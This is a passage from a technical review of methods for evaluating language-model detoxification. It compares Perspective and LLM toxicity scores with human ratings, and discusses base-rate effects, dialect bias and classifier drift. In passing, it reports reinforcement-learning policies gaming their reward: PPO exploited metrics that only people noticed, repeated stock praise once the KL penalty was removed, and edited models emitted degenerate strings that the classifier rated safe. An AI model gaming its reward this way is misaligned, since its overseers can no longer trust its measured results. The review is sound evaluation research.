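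The crowd results don't follow the order of the Perspective scores, though. GeDi has a lower toxicity probability than DAPT, but it lost to Quark by 9 points, while DAPT drew with Quark. This could be due to chance or to the question's wording, since GeDi's text was the least predictable in the comparison and a rater might well call a garbled sentence "unreasonable".

On WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts, Quark led both DAPT (16% to 10%) and PPO (15% to 8%). These gaps are in the same direction as the scores, but neither is much larger than its sampling error.

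A better design would have raters compare the worst of the 25 continuations from each system, because the score is based on that continuation. The expected gap between DAPT and Quark would then be about 32 points, which could be detected with a few dozen pairs. But the worst continuation is hard to identify. Letting Perspective choose it would bring the classifier back into the human test, and having people read all 25 would multiply the raters' work.

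### Sentiment is common enough for raters to see

The same arithmetic gives a very different result when a trait is common in the texts. For the sentiment test, Lu and colleagues used prompts that GPT-2 usually continues in one tone and trained the policy to produce the opposite. Raters compared 2,400 pairs, half from negative-to-positive steering and half from positive-to-negative. The next table shows the negative-to-positive results. The classifier labelled 46.6% of Quark's continuations positive, and the classifier gap is the difference between that share and the other system's.

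| System | Positive continuations | Classifier's gap, in points | Raters found Quark more positive | Raters found the other system more positive | Raters' gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0% | 47 | 58% | 4% | 54 |
| DAPT | 14.2% | 32 | 48% | 12% | 36 |
| CTRL | 18.9% | 28 | 46% | 12% | 34 |
| GeDi | 26.8% | 20 | 38% | 14% | 24 |
| DExperts | 36.4% | 10 | 32% | 18% | 14 |
| PPO | 43.1% | 3 | 16% | 6% | 10 |

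The raters' gaps fall in the same order as the classifier's and are similar in size. This is good evidence that the classifier measures something readers recognise, at least when the differences between systems are large. It also bears on the toxicity result, because a similar pool of workers, using the same kind of form and about as many pairs, had no trouble telling systems apart when the trait was common.

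The classifier and the raters agreed less when the goal was to turn positive prompts negative. Quark led GPT-2 by 72 points and DAPT by 60 on the classifier, but by only 33 and 39 in the human ratings. One possible explanation for the results in both directions is that the classifier, which has no neutral category, tends to label flat, factual text as negative. It would then overstate Quark's success with negative continuations and understate its success with positive ones. The papers report no test of this explanation.

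GPT-2's score of 0% follows from how the negative prompts were chosen. Liu and colleagues, who built the prompt sets, defined a prompt as negative if the classifier labelled all 25 of GPT-2's continuations negative. Fresh samples from the same prompts would probably include a few positive continuations.

DExperts showed a similar pattern in Liu and colleagues' own crowd test of 1,200 pairs. When the goal was to turn positive prompts negative, raters preferred DExperts to GPT-2, CTRL, DAPT and PPLM in 62% to 78% of comparisons. On the classifier, DExperts led those systems by 43 to 63 points. GeDi was within 4 points of DExperts on the classifier and also came close to it with raters. Liu and colleagues suggest that turning a positive prompt negative is easier than the reverse, though readers may find the turn unexpected.

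The differences between Ramamurthy and colleagues' main systems were smaller. On IMDb, the average sentiment score was 0.49 before fine-tuning, 0.54 after supervised fine-tuning on positive reviews, 0.60 with PPO and 0.61 with NLPO. Human raters also rated reinforcement learning above supervised fine-tuning. The team reports that NLPO beat PPO on both automatic metrics and human ratings when each followed supervised training. On the validation set, however, PPO with supervised training first scored slightly higher on sentiment than the equivalent NLPO model (0.626 against 0.620), while NLPO had slightly lower perplexity. Both differences were smaller than the variation between training runs.

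Ramamurthy and colleagues ran human tests on five text-generation tasks and found that the ratings generally agreed with the automatic scores. The main exception was PPO applied after supervised training. It improved the automatic scores on every task, but on two of the five, raters preferred the model with only supervised training. They suspect that PPO had exploited the metrics in ways that only people noticed.

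### Perplexity and rated fluency

In these studies, perplexity poorly predicted which of two systems people would call more fluent. It correctly identified GeDi as less fluent than Quark in the toxicity test, where GeDi had a perplexity of 60 against Quark's 12 and lost on fluency by 29% to 15%. But PPO, with a perplexity of 14, lost to Quark by 28% to 18%, while DExperts, at 32, lost by only 26% to 21%. The sampling error is too large to conclude that DExperts was more fluent than PPO, but raters clearly did not see a difference as large as the perplexity scores suggest.

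Automatic scores and human ratings disagree more sharply in the sentiment test. When the systems turned negative prompts positive, GeDi's perplexity was four times Quark's, but raters chose each as more fluent 26% of the time. Raters also found Quark more fluent than GPT-2, by 36% to 10%, even though GPT-2 had a lower perplexity (11.4 against 14.5), which should indicate more fluent text.

Raters may have preferred Quark partly because they like cheerful text. When Quark had to make positive prompts negative, its perplexity was about the same as before, but its lead over GPT-2 on fluency fell from 26 points to 4 (28% against 24%). That drop has no obvious explanation if raters judged fluency independently of tone. Fluency ratings are also noisy. In a separate Quark experiment on repetitive text, agreement between raters on fluency was 0.35 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement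 and 0 is no better than chance.

Lu and colleagues took the baseline results in the Quark paper from the DExperts paper. For the toxicity test, the perplexities of PPLM, GeDi, DAPT and DExperts are the same in both papers, but GPT-2's is 25.5 in the DExperts paper and 11.3 in the Quark paper. The most likely explanation is that Lu and colleagues calculated perplexity differently for the systems they ran themselves. If so, Quark's 12.5 cannot validly be compared with DExperts' 32.4. Compared with GPT-2's perplexity in their respective papers, DExperts' is 27% higher and Quark's is 10% higher. Quark still does better, but there is much less support for the claim that earlier methods badly damage fluency.

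Average perplexity can also misrepresent the quality of a text. PPLM averaged 142 in the sentiment test, which Liu and colleagues attribute to occasional continuations with extremely high values, not to generally poor writing. Ramamurthy and colleagues found the opposite problem, text that was worse than its perplexity suggested, when they removed the KL penalty from PPO. The sentiment score jumped from 0.60 to 0.84 because the policy had learned to write stock phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about. Perplexity rose only from 34 to 42, because stock phrases are grammatical and quite predictable even where they don't belong. The drop in the share of distinct word pairs, from 0.28 to 0.20, is a better sign of the problem.

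### One classifier as reward and test

Quark trains on Perspective's toxicity score and also reports that score in its results. This is circular, because a policy can improve the score either by no longer writing things that people find toxic or by avoiding harmless wording that the classifier wrongly penalises, and a test with the same classifier can't separate the two. Liu and colleagues note that toxicity classifiers overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority groups, so a policy might improve its score by not mentioning them, and false positives can also distort the scores that remain after detoxification.

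The circularity matters most for comparisons between methods. DExperts was trained on human-annotated comments and never optimised Perspective's score. DAPT used Perspective only once, to choose its training documents. Quark's policy was adjusted to the score over thousands of steps, and presumably the PPO baseline's was too. The lower scores of Quark (0.035) and PPO (0.044), against 0.128 for DExperts, therefore reflect both lower toxicity and a better fit to Perspective. Crowd ratings could have separated these effects, but the crowd's 14% to 10% preference for Quark over DExperts is within the sampling error. Lu and colleagues also queried Perspective in 2022 but copied the older systems' scores from a 2021 paper, which further complicates the comparison because Google changes the classifier over time.

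Lu and colleagues tested a variation that would be the better system by Perspective's toxicity score alone, but it did worse on measures of fluency and diversity. When they trained only on the highest-scoring fifth of the samples, toxicity probability on the validation prompts fell from 0.035 to 0.014, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43.

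The sentiment results are circular in the same way, because one sentiment classifier selected the prompts, supplied Quark's reward and scored its output. The human ratings largely resolve this problem, because the gaps were wide enough for raters to confirm. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit Perspective's biases, and they present the crowd study as a check that the text really is less toxic. The check was adequate for the comparison with GPT-2.

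Training and testing with different classifiers does not guarantee independence either. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained one reward classifier on 10% of the IMDb labels and tested the resulting policy with another trained on all of them. PPO scored 0.598, compared with 0.602 when the reward classifier was also trained on all the labels. This suggests that a reward classifier trained on few labels can be good enough. It is weaker evidence about overfitting to the reward, since the two classifiers were trained on overlapping reviews and probably share many mistakes.

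### A second classifier in the wrong language

Hu and colleagues based their 2026 detoxification experiment on Hugging Face's public recipe, *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, which uses the company's reinforcement learning library, TRL. The reward is the raw score that a hate-speech classifier trained on English text gives to the label "neutral". Hugging Face used raw scores because training went more smoothly than with probabilities. It also kept only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, because harmless prompts rarely led to toxic text and so gave the optimiser little to learn from. Quark's raters also saw little toxic text for the same reason.

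Hugging Face tested each model on 400 toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions and scored the next 30 tokens it generated. No people rated the outputs. The average toxicity score fell from 0.188 to 0.092 for a model with 2.7 billion parameters and from 0.163 to 0.115 for one with 125 million. For GPT-J, which has 6 billion, it fell from 0.170 to 0.151, a change about as large as its standard error.

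The only source given in the recipe for these scores is Hugging Face's standard toxicity metric. By default, that metric loads the same classifier that supplied the reward, which would make the test circular. But an evaluation script by the developer younesbelkada (2023), in *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models*, uses the recipe's dataset, sample size and output length but loads a different classifier, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, the Danish one that Hu and colleagues also used. That classifier probably produced the recipe's scores, although the recipe does not confirm this.

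According to Alexandra Institute's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, the classifier's developers fine-tuned a language model pretrained on Danish, using social media posts they had annotated together with Danmarks Radio, Denmark's public broadcaster. Even in Danish, the classifier is not very accurate. DaNLP's *Hate Speech Detection*, the documentation for the library that includes it, reports an F1 score of 48.6 out of 100 for finding offensive texts in a Danish test set.

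In one example, Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity* scores two English sentences with both the metric's default classifier and a Danish one.

| Sentence | Default English classifier | Danish classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "she went to the library" | 0.0002 | 0.0176 |
| "he is a douchebag" | 0.8564 | 0.0203 |

The Danish classifier gives the insult almost the same score as the text about the trip to the library. The card includes this classifier as an example of how to load an alternative model, which may be why the recipe uses it.

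Two sentences are too few to show how the classifier treats English in general, and it evidently responds to some English text. If it produced the recipe's scores, which averaged 0.16 to 0.19 before training, some continuations must have scored well above 0.02. It may be reacting to words that Danish shares with English, such as "idiot", or to English swear words that Danes use online. A fall in the score would then show that the policy writes fewer of those words, but the policy could stay just as abusive in terms the classifier doesn't recognise and still appear detoxified.

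The scores from the three additional classifiers in Hu and colleagues' experiment are therefore better evidence of detoxification than the Danish classifier's scores. The original recipe has no reported cross-check of this kind, but anyone who reuses it could easily add one by rescoring the saved continuations with an English classifier not used in training.

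## Toxicity scores compared with human judgements of the same texts

Comparing systems pair by pair reveals little when toxic text is rare, as the ties in Quark's comparisons showed. Researchers can instead have people rate individual texts that a classifier has already scored, and deliberately include many with high scores. The main study of this kind found that Perspective and human raters largely agree on which detoxification methods work. It also found that, after strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the texts that still got very high Perspective scores to be non-toxic.

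### Three ways to detoxify one model

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested three methods, alone and in combination, for detoxifying a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. The first was to remove pages with high Perspective scores and train a new model on the rest. The strictest version removed every page scoring above 0.05, which left 22% of the pages. The second was to filter the output. The model generated up to four continuations, stopping at the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01. If none scored that low, the filter returned the lowest-scoring one. The third was PPLM, the gradient-based steering method.

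Together, the three methods cut the automatically measured toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.01 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic ones. The researchers doubted that further improvements to such low scores meant anything, so they used human raters.

The researchers prepared 300 texts for each model, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each text. Raters read the prompt but judged only what the continuation added to it. If the prompt is "Poor people don't deserve to live", the ending "in nice houses" counts as toxic and "in squalor" does not, although neither phrase is offensive on its own. The researchers discarded "not sure" answers, about 1% of the total, and averaged the rest.

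A random sample would have contained almost no high-scoring texts. The team therefore drew 15% of each sample from texts that scored at least 0.75 together with their prompts, and another 15% from those between 0.5 and 0.75. They gave these texts less weight in each model's overall averages to correct for the oversampling.

The average scores and the average human ratings fell together. With few exceptions, a method that did better on one also did better on the other. This is good evidence that Perspective can distinguish a more toxic model from a less toxic one when the difference is large.

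High scores on individual texts were much less reliable. People found far fewer than three-quarters of the continuations scoring above 0.75 toxic, although at least that share should have been toxic if a score gave the probability that readers find a text toxic. The gap widened as detoxification became stronger, and for the most strongly detoxified models, most of these continuations were false positives.

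The evidence is most limited for the strongest treatment, which combined all three methods. That model produced so little text with high toxicity scores that the sample contained only three examples from the top band. The trend across the weaker treatments is more convincing than any figure for that model.

Detoxification didn't always weaken the rank correlation between Perspective scores and human ratings. The correlation was 0.49 for the original model, 0.30 after the strictest training filter and 0.17 with output filtering added. But it was 0.59 for PPLM alone and 0.49 for all three methods together.

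The raters also disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the original model's texts, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The instructions left it unclear how to rate satire, quoted abuse, neutral reports of war crimes or rudeness about Nazis. Some of the classifier's apparent errors must come from this uncertainty about what counts as toxic, but it probably doesn't explain why the errors became more common after detoxification, since alpha was almost the same (0.48) across the texts of all the models.

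### Why high scores become less reliable

A classifier's flags can become less reliable when there is less toxic text to find, even if the classifier itself doesn't change. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The table applies these invented rates to 10,000 texts from each of two models.

| | Model A: 10% of texts toxic | Model B: 0.5% of texts toxic |
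|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 1,000 | 50 |
| Toxic texts flagged | 800 | 40 |
| Other texts flagged | 90 | about 100 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 90% | 29% |
| Accuracy (share of all texts labelled correctly) | 97% | 99% |

The classifier flags far fewer of Model B's texts, about 140 against 890, so it correctly ranks Model B as less toxic. But most of those 140 flags are wrong. Both of Welbl and colleagues' findings follow from this arithmetic. Accuracy does not show this problem because it rises as precision falls.

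The example also shows that a score can have a floor. A model that never wrote anything toxic would still get about 100 flags per 10,000 texts. If the errors were spread evenly, 22% of prompts would have at least one flagged text among their 25 continuations, giving the model a toxicity probability of 0.22. Perspective's real rate of false flags must be much lower on this kind of text, because a toxicity probability of 0.01 corresponds to only about 0.04% of continuations. But any imperfect classifier has some floor, and a developer who wants to go below it has to stop the model from writing harmless text that the classifier flags.

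In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the rules of various Reddit communities and asked which comments it would remove. In a balanced test, where moderators had removed half of the comments, the model's precision was 83%. On a live stream, where moderators removed about 2%, precision was 6.2%, even though accuracy rose from 70% to 90%. Most of the drop in precision is due to the rarity of removals, since the error rates from the balanced test would give a precision of about 9% at a 2% removal rate.

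Those figures probably understate the model's performance, because moderators overlook some comments. When the researchers reread its apparent false positives from one news community, they agreed with the model's classification in 48% of cases.

A toxicity score can be calibrated so that 0.7 matches a 70% chance of toxicity for one mixture of texts, but that match no longer holds when the mixture changes. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) goes further and argues that Perspective's scores don't correspond to any interpretable real-world quantity.

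### What the false positives have in common

Perspective was trained on people's comments in online discussions, and it seems to do worse on text from language models. When Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts, they agreed with its toxicity labels on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. The samples are small, and the researchers did the judging themselves.

Part of the difficulty comes from the standard test, which cuts off every continuation after 20 tokens. The cut can fall inside a word, turning "assembly" into "ass", and the classifier reacts to the fragment. Twenty tokens may also be too few for anyone to judge what a sentence means.

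Welbl and colleagues repeated their automatic tests with continuations of up to 100 tokens that ended with a complete sentence. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability fell from 0.44 to 0.37 for the original model and from 0.17 to 0.04 for the model with the strictest training filter. This pattern is consistent with fragments and missing context causing a larger share of the flags in the filtered model. However, the new test changed both the length and the endings, and a longer text can dilute one offensive phrase.

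Kumar and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 about 4,100 replies that it had moderated incorrectly, this time with the comment each one answered. This corrected 40% of the false positives but only 6% of the cases in which the model had missed a reply that moderators removed.

Words for minority groups are another common cause. In Welbl and colleagues' study, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the original model's continuations, but in 4.1% of those with a Perspective score above 0.5. For the model with the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of high-scoring continuations. The share containing "Muslim" also rose, from 3.9% to 11.7%.

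These increases could have happened without the filtered model writing about gay people more often. If the number of flagged texts containing "gay" had stayed the same while all other flags fell tenfold, their share of all flagged texts would also have risen from 4% to about 30%. Filtering removed most of the swearing and insults, leaving the texts that the classifier flags because of a single word. One of the researchers read a random sample of 50 of these texts and considered 32% false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

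### Prompts in African-American English

Classifiers tend to give higher toxicity scores to African-American English. Welbl and colleagues tested the effect on generated text by using tweets as prompts. The original model had a toxicity probability of 0.72 after tweets in African-American English and 0.59 after tweets in White-aligned English. Human raters saw almost no difference, with average toxicity ratings of 0.11 and 0.10.

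The two results are more compatible than they look, although the researchers took their apparent disagreement as a sign of the limits of automatic evaluation. The automatic figures are based on the worst of 25 continuations, whereas the human ratings are averages over single texts. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, 0.72 and 0.59 would correspond to about 5.0% and 3.5% of continuations being toxic. The human test used 100 texts per dialect, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.02, so it could not have detected a gap of 1.5 percentage points.

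The human ratings therefore do not prove that Perspective was wrong about these continuations. The raters may also share some of Perspective's bias, because their instructions did not alert them to dialect or to the friendly use of reclaimed slurs.

### Topics and dialects that detoxified models lose

A toxicity score can't show whether a model has learned to avoid harmless topics and dialects, because avoiding them can improve the score. Welbl and colleagues tested for this by measuring loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on text that people had written. Before filtering, the model had nearly the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). After filtering, its loss was higher for women. Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterwards.

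African-American English makes up only about 0.07% of the documents in C4. The model trained on unfiltered data already performed worse on tweets in the dialect, with a loss of 5.53 compared with 4.77 on White-aligned tweets, and filtering the training data widened the gap.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with GPT-2 and four detoxification methods. Some of their evidence comes from pairs of tweets with the same meaning in African-American and White-aligned English, which rules out a difference in topic. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and at the strongest setting they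 plotted for GeDi, it was nearly 400 times as high.

Crowd workers also compared each method's continuations with ordinary GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They generally found the detoxified continuations less toxic, but also less fluent, less consistent in style and further off topic on African-American prompts than on White-aligned ones. GeDi won on topicality only half as often on African-American prompts as on White-aligned ones. One of its continuations read "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The methods were trained on news comments and the prompts were tweets, so the change of medium may explain part of the general loss of quality.

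Xu and colleagues trace the difference between dialects to the labelled comments used in all four methods. Many annotators don't know African-American English and mistake it for rudeness. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words for those groups appear unusually often in toxic comments. A classifier trained on such data learns to associate the dialect and the group names with toxicity. The researchers expect similar effects in sentiment control, because sentiment datasets also contain racial biases.

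An ordinary quality check can miss all this. On RealToxicityPrompts, Welbl and colleagues' raters judged the detoxified models' text to be about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as the original model's, with differences of at most four percentage points. Those prompts come from general web pages, and few are likely to be in a minority dialect.

Loss can also understate the damage. Suppose that an output filter discards three out of four texts that mention women and lets everything else through. Each text that mentions women keeps at least a quarter of its original probability, so the loss on a 50-token text rises by at most ln(4)/50, or about 0.03, per token. A reader would notice that the model wrote about women much less often, but the loss would barely change.

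### Does the finding apply to reinforcement learning?

Welbl and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, but the base-rate arithmetic still applies, because it depends on how much toxic text remains and not on how the rest was removed. If a policy rarely writes toxic text, a high share of the texts that the classifier flags will tend to be false positives, unless training has also removed the harmless text that the classifier flags.

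That exception matters when a classifier supplies the reward, because the policy loses reward for false positives as well as for toxic texts. The loss of minority topics could therefore be worse than with filtering. If the same classifier is used to test the policy, it should find few texts of either kind, and the remaining errors are more likely to be toxic texts with low scores. If a different classifier is used, its own false positives may remain. Human raters would therefore need to read many low-scoring texts as well as the high-scoring ones.

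*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports Detoxify classifier scores for messages that volunteers wrote for a training set. Messages that moderators or other volunteers had removed scored higher on average than the rest, but still very low (2.0% against 0.6% for obscenity). Many removed messages were ungrammatical or wrong rather than toxic, so the comparison doesn't measure how often Detoxify misses toxicity, but it does show that a low toxicity score is a poor guide to whether people will accept a text.

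InstructGPT allows a more direct comparison because OpenAI tuned it with PPO on human preferences and then had both Perspective and people score its outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) covers three 175-billion-parameter models: GPT-3, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on examples written by labellers, and InstructGPT. The table gives their average Perspective scores on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with and without an added instruction.

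| Model | No instruction | Told to be polite and respectful | Told to be biased and offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Tuning on human preferences made InstructGPT better at following instructions, including the instruction to be offensive, but did not make it less toxic by default. Human labellers rated outputs for 1,729 prompts, and their ratings showed the same pattern as the automatic scores with and without an instruction to be respectful. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only with that instruction.

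Labellers rated the model fine-tuned on examples the least toxic of the three, whereas its Perspective score with the respectful instruction was level with InstructGPT's. But labellers also rated its continuations the least consistent with the prompts and preferred its outputs least. The researchers suspect that it wrote very short or degenerate text. This model would have looked like the best one if judged on toxicity alone, whether by a person or a classifier.

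Perspective's scores broadly agreed with human judgements, which is encouraging, but the test was easy for the classifier. The researchers chose prompts evenly across the range of toxicity, so toxic continuations were much more common than in normal use. Precision is usually good when toxic text is common. The result is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust a high score when the model rarely produces toxic text.

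### What a 96% agreement rate can hide

*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports very high agreement between a classifier and human annotators on answers from a model that had become much safer. The paper studies knowledge editing, which changes selected weights in a model so that it refuses a particular harmful request. The classifier was Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted to label each answer safe or unsafe. Two annotators labelled the same answers and settled their disagreements by discussion.

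The test set contained only 100 items, so each percentage point of agreement represents one answer. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2-7B, in English. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

| | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the classifier called unsafe | 84 | 7 |
| Answers people called unsafe | 88 | 3 |
| Agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Classifier's flags that people confirmed | 84 of 84 | 3 of 7 |
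| Cohen's kappa | 0.83 | 0.58 |

After editing, the classifier flagged four more answers than the annotators did, and the two disagreed on four answers in total. All four disagreements were therefore false flags, and the classifier's precision was 43%. A classifier that called every answer safe would have agreed with the annotators 97% of the time, more often than the real one did. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, does show the decline.

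Seven flagged answers are too few for a firm estimate of the precision, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 82%. The researchers' conclusion that their evaluation is reliable holds for the main result, since unsafe answers became rare by both measures, but not for the few answers that the classifier still flags.

The human check also left out the study's most serious problem, which was that some edited models answered harmful requests with strings such as "Car. Car. Car." The classifier correctly labelled these strings safe, although the models had stopped working. In a test on 50 items, almost all the output of three edited models was repetitive in this way. The researchers chose the model that did this least for the comparison with human judgements.

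### Language models as toxicity raters

Perspective will soon be unavailable. Language models are the obvious replacement and often outperform it in direct comparisons. On 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, Kumar and colleagues measured an accuracy of 73% for GPT-4 and 66% for Perspective. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), Perspective did no better than chance, though small classifiers fine-tuned for the task slightly outperformed the large language models.

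Agreement with human labels varies a lot between similar models. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested several on online posts, and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest agreement, with a kappa of 0.72. GPT-5-mini found 98% of the toxic posts, but only half of the posts it flagged were toxic. A study that used GPT-5-mini to score a detoxified model's output would count many harmless texts as toxic.

The base-rate problem affects these raters as well. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested a language-model judge on hate speech written by other language models. The judge's accuracy rose from 87% on the original set of texts to 91% on an extended set, but its precision fell from 82% to 79%. Together with the judge's recall, these figures imply that hateful texts made up about 47% of the original set and 26% of the extended one, and that the judge wrongly flagged 18% of harmless texts in the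 original set and 9% in the extended one. Precision fell despite the lower false-alarm rate because hateful texts were rarer in the extended set.

Language models also have biases. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven of them with crowd labels on news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 22% of 1.25 million comments toxic, against 7.6% for the crowd, so at most 35% of its flags could match the crowd's. It was especially likely to flag comments that address someone directly. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

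A detoxification method could exploit this bias by making a model write less often in the second person. The bias did not appear in conversations with chatbots, so it may matter less for assistants than for models that continue web text.

A good overall agreement score would not rule out such a bias. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply in a discussion thread, according to the crowd's labels. Yue and Vance proved that a rater with a kappa of 0.9 could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Comparisons between language models carry a similar risk, because two models can differ in style as well as in toxicity.

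Human labels are an uncertain standard too. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines texts for which more than one label is defensible but raters must pick one. In its toxicity test, allowing for a small amount of this hidden uncertainty doubled the estimated share of toxic outputs. The choice of agreement measure also changed which of five language-model judges looked best. Some of the "false positives" in all these studies may therefore be texts that raters would also have labelled toxic if they could have given two answers.

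The most direct way to check precision is to have people read a sample of the flagged texts. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) did this for 200 conversations between software developers that a language model had labelled toxic. Readers judged 7 of them (3.5%) not toxic. The full procedure also sends selected cases to people for correction, which may remove some of the hardest ones, so the model alone might do worse. Reading 200 flagged outputs from a detoxified policy would take little more work and would show how much of its remaining toxicity score comes from toxic text.

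## Changes in the toxicity classifier over time

Researchers can also check whether a toxicity classifier has changed by rescoring the same texts with a later version and comparing the new scores with the old ones. Any difference must come from the classifier. This test shows whether scores from different years are comparable, but not which version is closer to readers' judgement. Perspective's scores from different years are not comparable, and the service closes on 31 December 2026.

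### Old prompts, new scores

The scores published with RealToxicityPrompts date from 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, sent the same prompts to Perspective again in February 2023. The number scoring above 0.5 had fallen 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 from non-toxic to toxic.

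Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for a prompt about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The score for "They have made assloads of animated shorts" rose from 0.14 to 0.60. The later version seems better at spotting swear words inside longer words and at ignoring harmless words that look like swear words. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Perspective built on Charformer, a network that works from characters instead of whole words, which may help with both.

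The fall of almost half probably overstates how much the classifier changed on ordinary text. Very toxic sentences are rare on the web, so filling the dataset's top band with 25,000 of them meant searching many pages, which also picked up harmless sentences that the 2020 version overrated. Even an equally accurate classifier would score many of those sentences lower because it makes different mistakes. In 2023, only 5,228 sentences still scored 0.75 or more.

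### Rankings that moved without new text

UDDIA, a detoxification method that adjusts GPT-2 during generation, gives a cleaner comparison because nobody selected its continuations by score. Its paper, from late 2022, reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations a few months later and got 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop.

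Suppose another team had then developed a method that produced exactly the same text as UDDIA. If the team had scored its own output and used UDDIA's published figure as the baseline, it would have reported a 29% reduction in expected maximum toxicity.

Copying baselines in this way is common. UDDIA's paper, like Quark's, took its baseline scores from the 2021 DExperts paper. Because Perspective's scores have tended to fall, the practice favours the most recently scored system. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA and five older systems together, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others than it had in its own paper, and DAPT looked less toxic. The size of the change differed between systems, so a single correction factor cannot correct the old comparisons.

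The same team rescored the outputs of 37 models on HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public leaderboard then less than six months old. HELM's main toxicity measure is the toxic fraction, the share of continuations that Perspective classes as toxic. Rescoring changed the toxic fraction of 13 models and the rank of 24, so at least 11 models changed rank only because other models' scores changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd.

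The models were so close together that small changes in score could cause large changes in rank. After rescoring, the models in 27th to 32nd place all had toxic fractions of 9.5% or 9.6%, so their ranking would be fragile even with a stable classifier. The timing of the score changes is more informative than the changes in rank. Scores for older entries shifted within months, while those for the newest entries stayed the same.

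Rescoring the continuations would not make HELM's figures comparable with those in most detoxification papers either, because HELM used five continuations per prompt instead of 25. It also counted identical toxic continuations only once but still divided by five, so a model that produced the same insult five times had a toxic fraction of 20% on that prompt, not 100%.

### Two definitions of a toxic prompt

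Many studies report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. According to Pozzobon and colleagues, these studies usually score the new continuations but keep the 2020 labels for the prompts. The prompt about arthropods therefore still counts as toxic, and a model gets credit for continuing it harmlessly.

The following example uses invented rates to show the effect. Suppose a model produces at least one toxic continuation for 80% of the roughly 11,500 prompts that both versions label toxic, 40% of the 10,000 that only the 2020 version labels toxic, and 30% of the other 77,000.

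| Labels used for the prompts | Toxicity probability on toxic prompts | Toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 labels | 61% | 30% |
| 2023 labels | 80% | 31% |

Both figures rise even though every continuation and its score stay the same, because the relabelled prompts were the least risky in the toxic group and become the riskiest in the non-toxic group. Pozzobon and colleagues found the same pattern in five real models when they updated the prompt labels, with the larger rise on toxic prompts. Studies that keep the old labels therefore make models look safer than they are.

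The problem is much smaller for studies that use only non-toxic prompts, as the main DExperts comparison did. Of the 77,272 prompts labelled non-toxic in 2020, 0.3% had been relabelled toxic by 2023.

### Rules for rescoring

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their continuations together with the scores and the date of scoring. Anyone comparing a new method with an older one should rescore the older method's continuations and assume that scores for unpublished continuations are out of date. Leaderboard maintainers should keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, they should rescore every model, and mark or remove any they can't rescore.

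These rules can be followed only while the classifier exists. According to Perspective API's closure notice, there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and Jigsaw offers no direct migration support. Jigsaw planned to handle requests for access and larger quotas only until February 2026, so a laboratory without access has probably missed its chance. A laboratory with access can still score texts in December. A standard test of 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts produces 250,000 texts, which would take about three days to score at one request per second.

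### A survey of 241 papers

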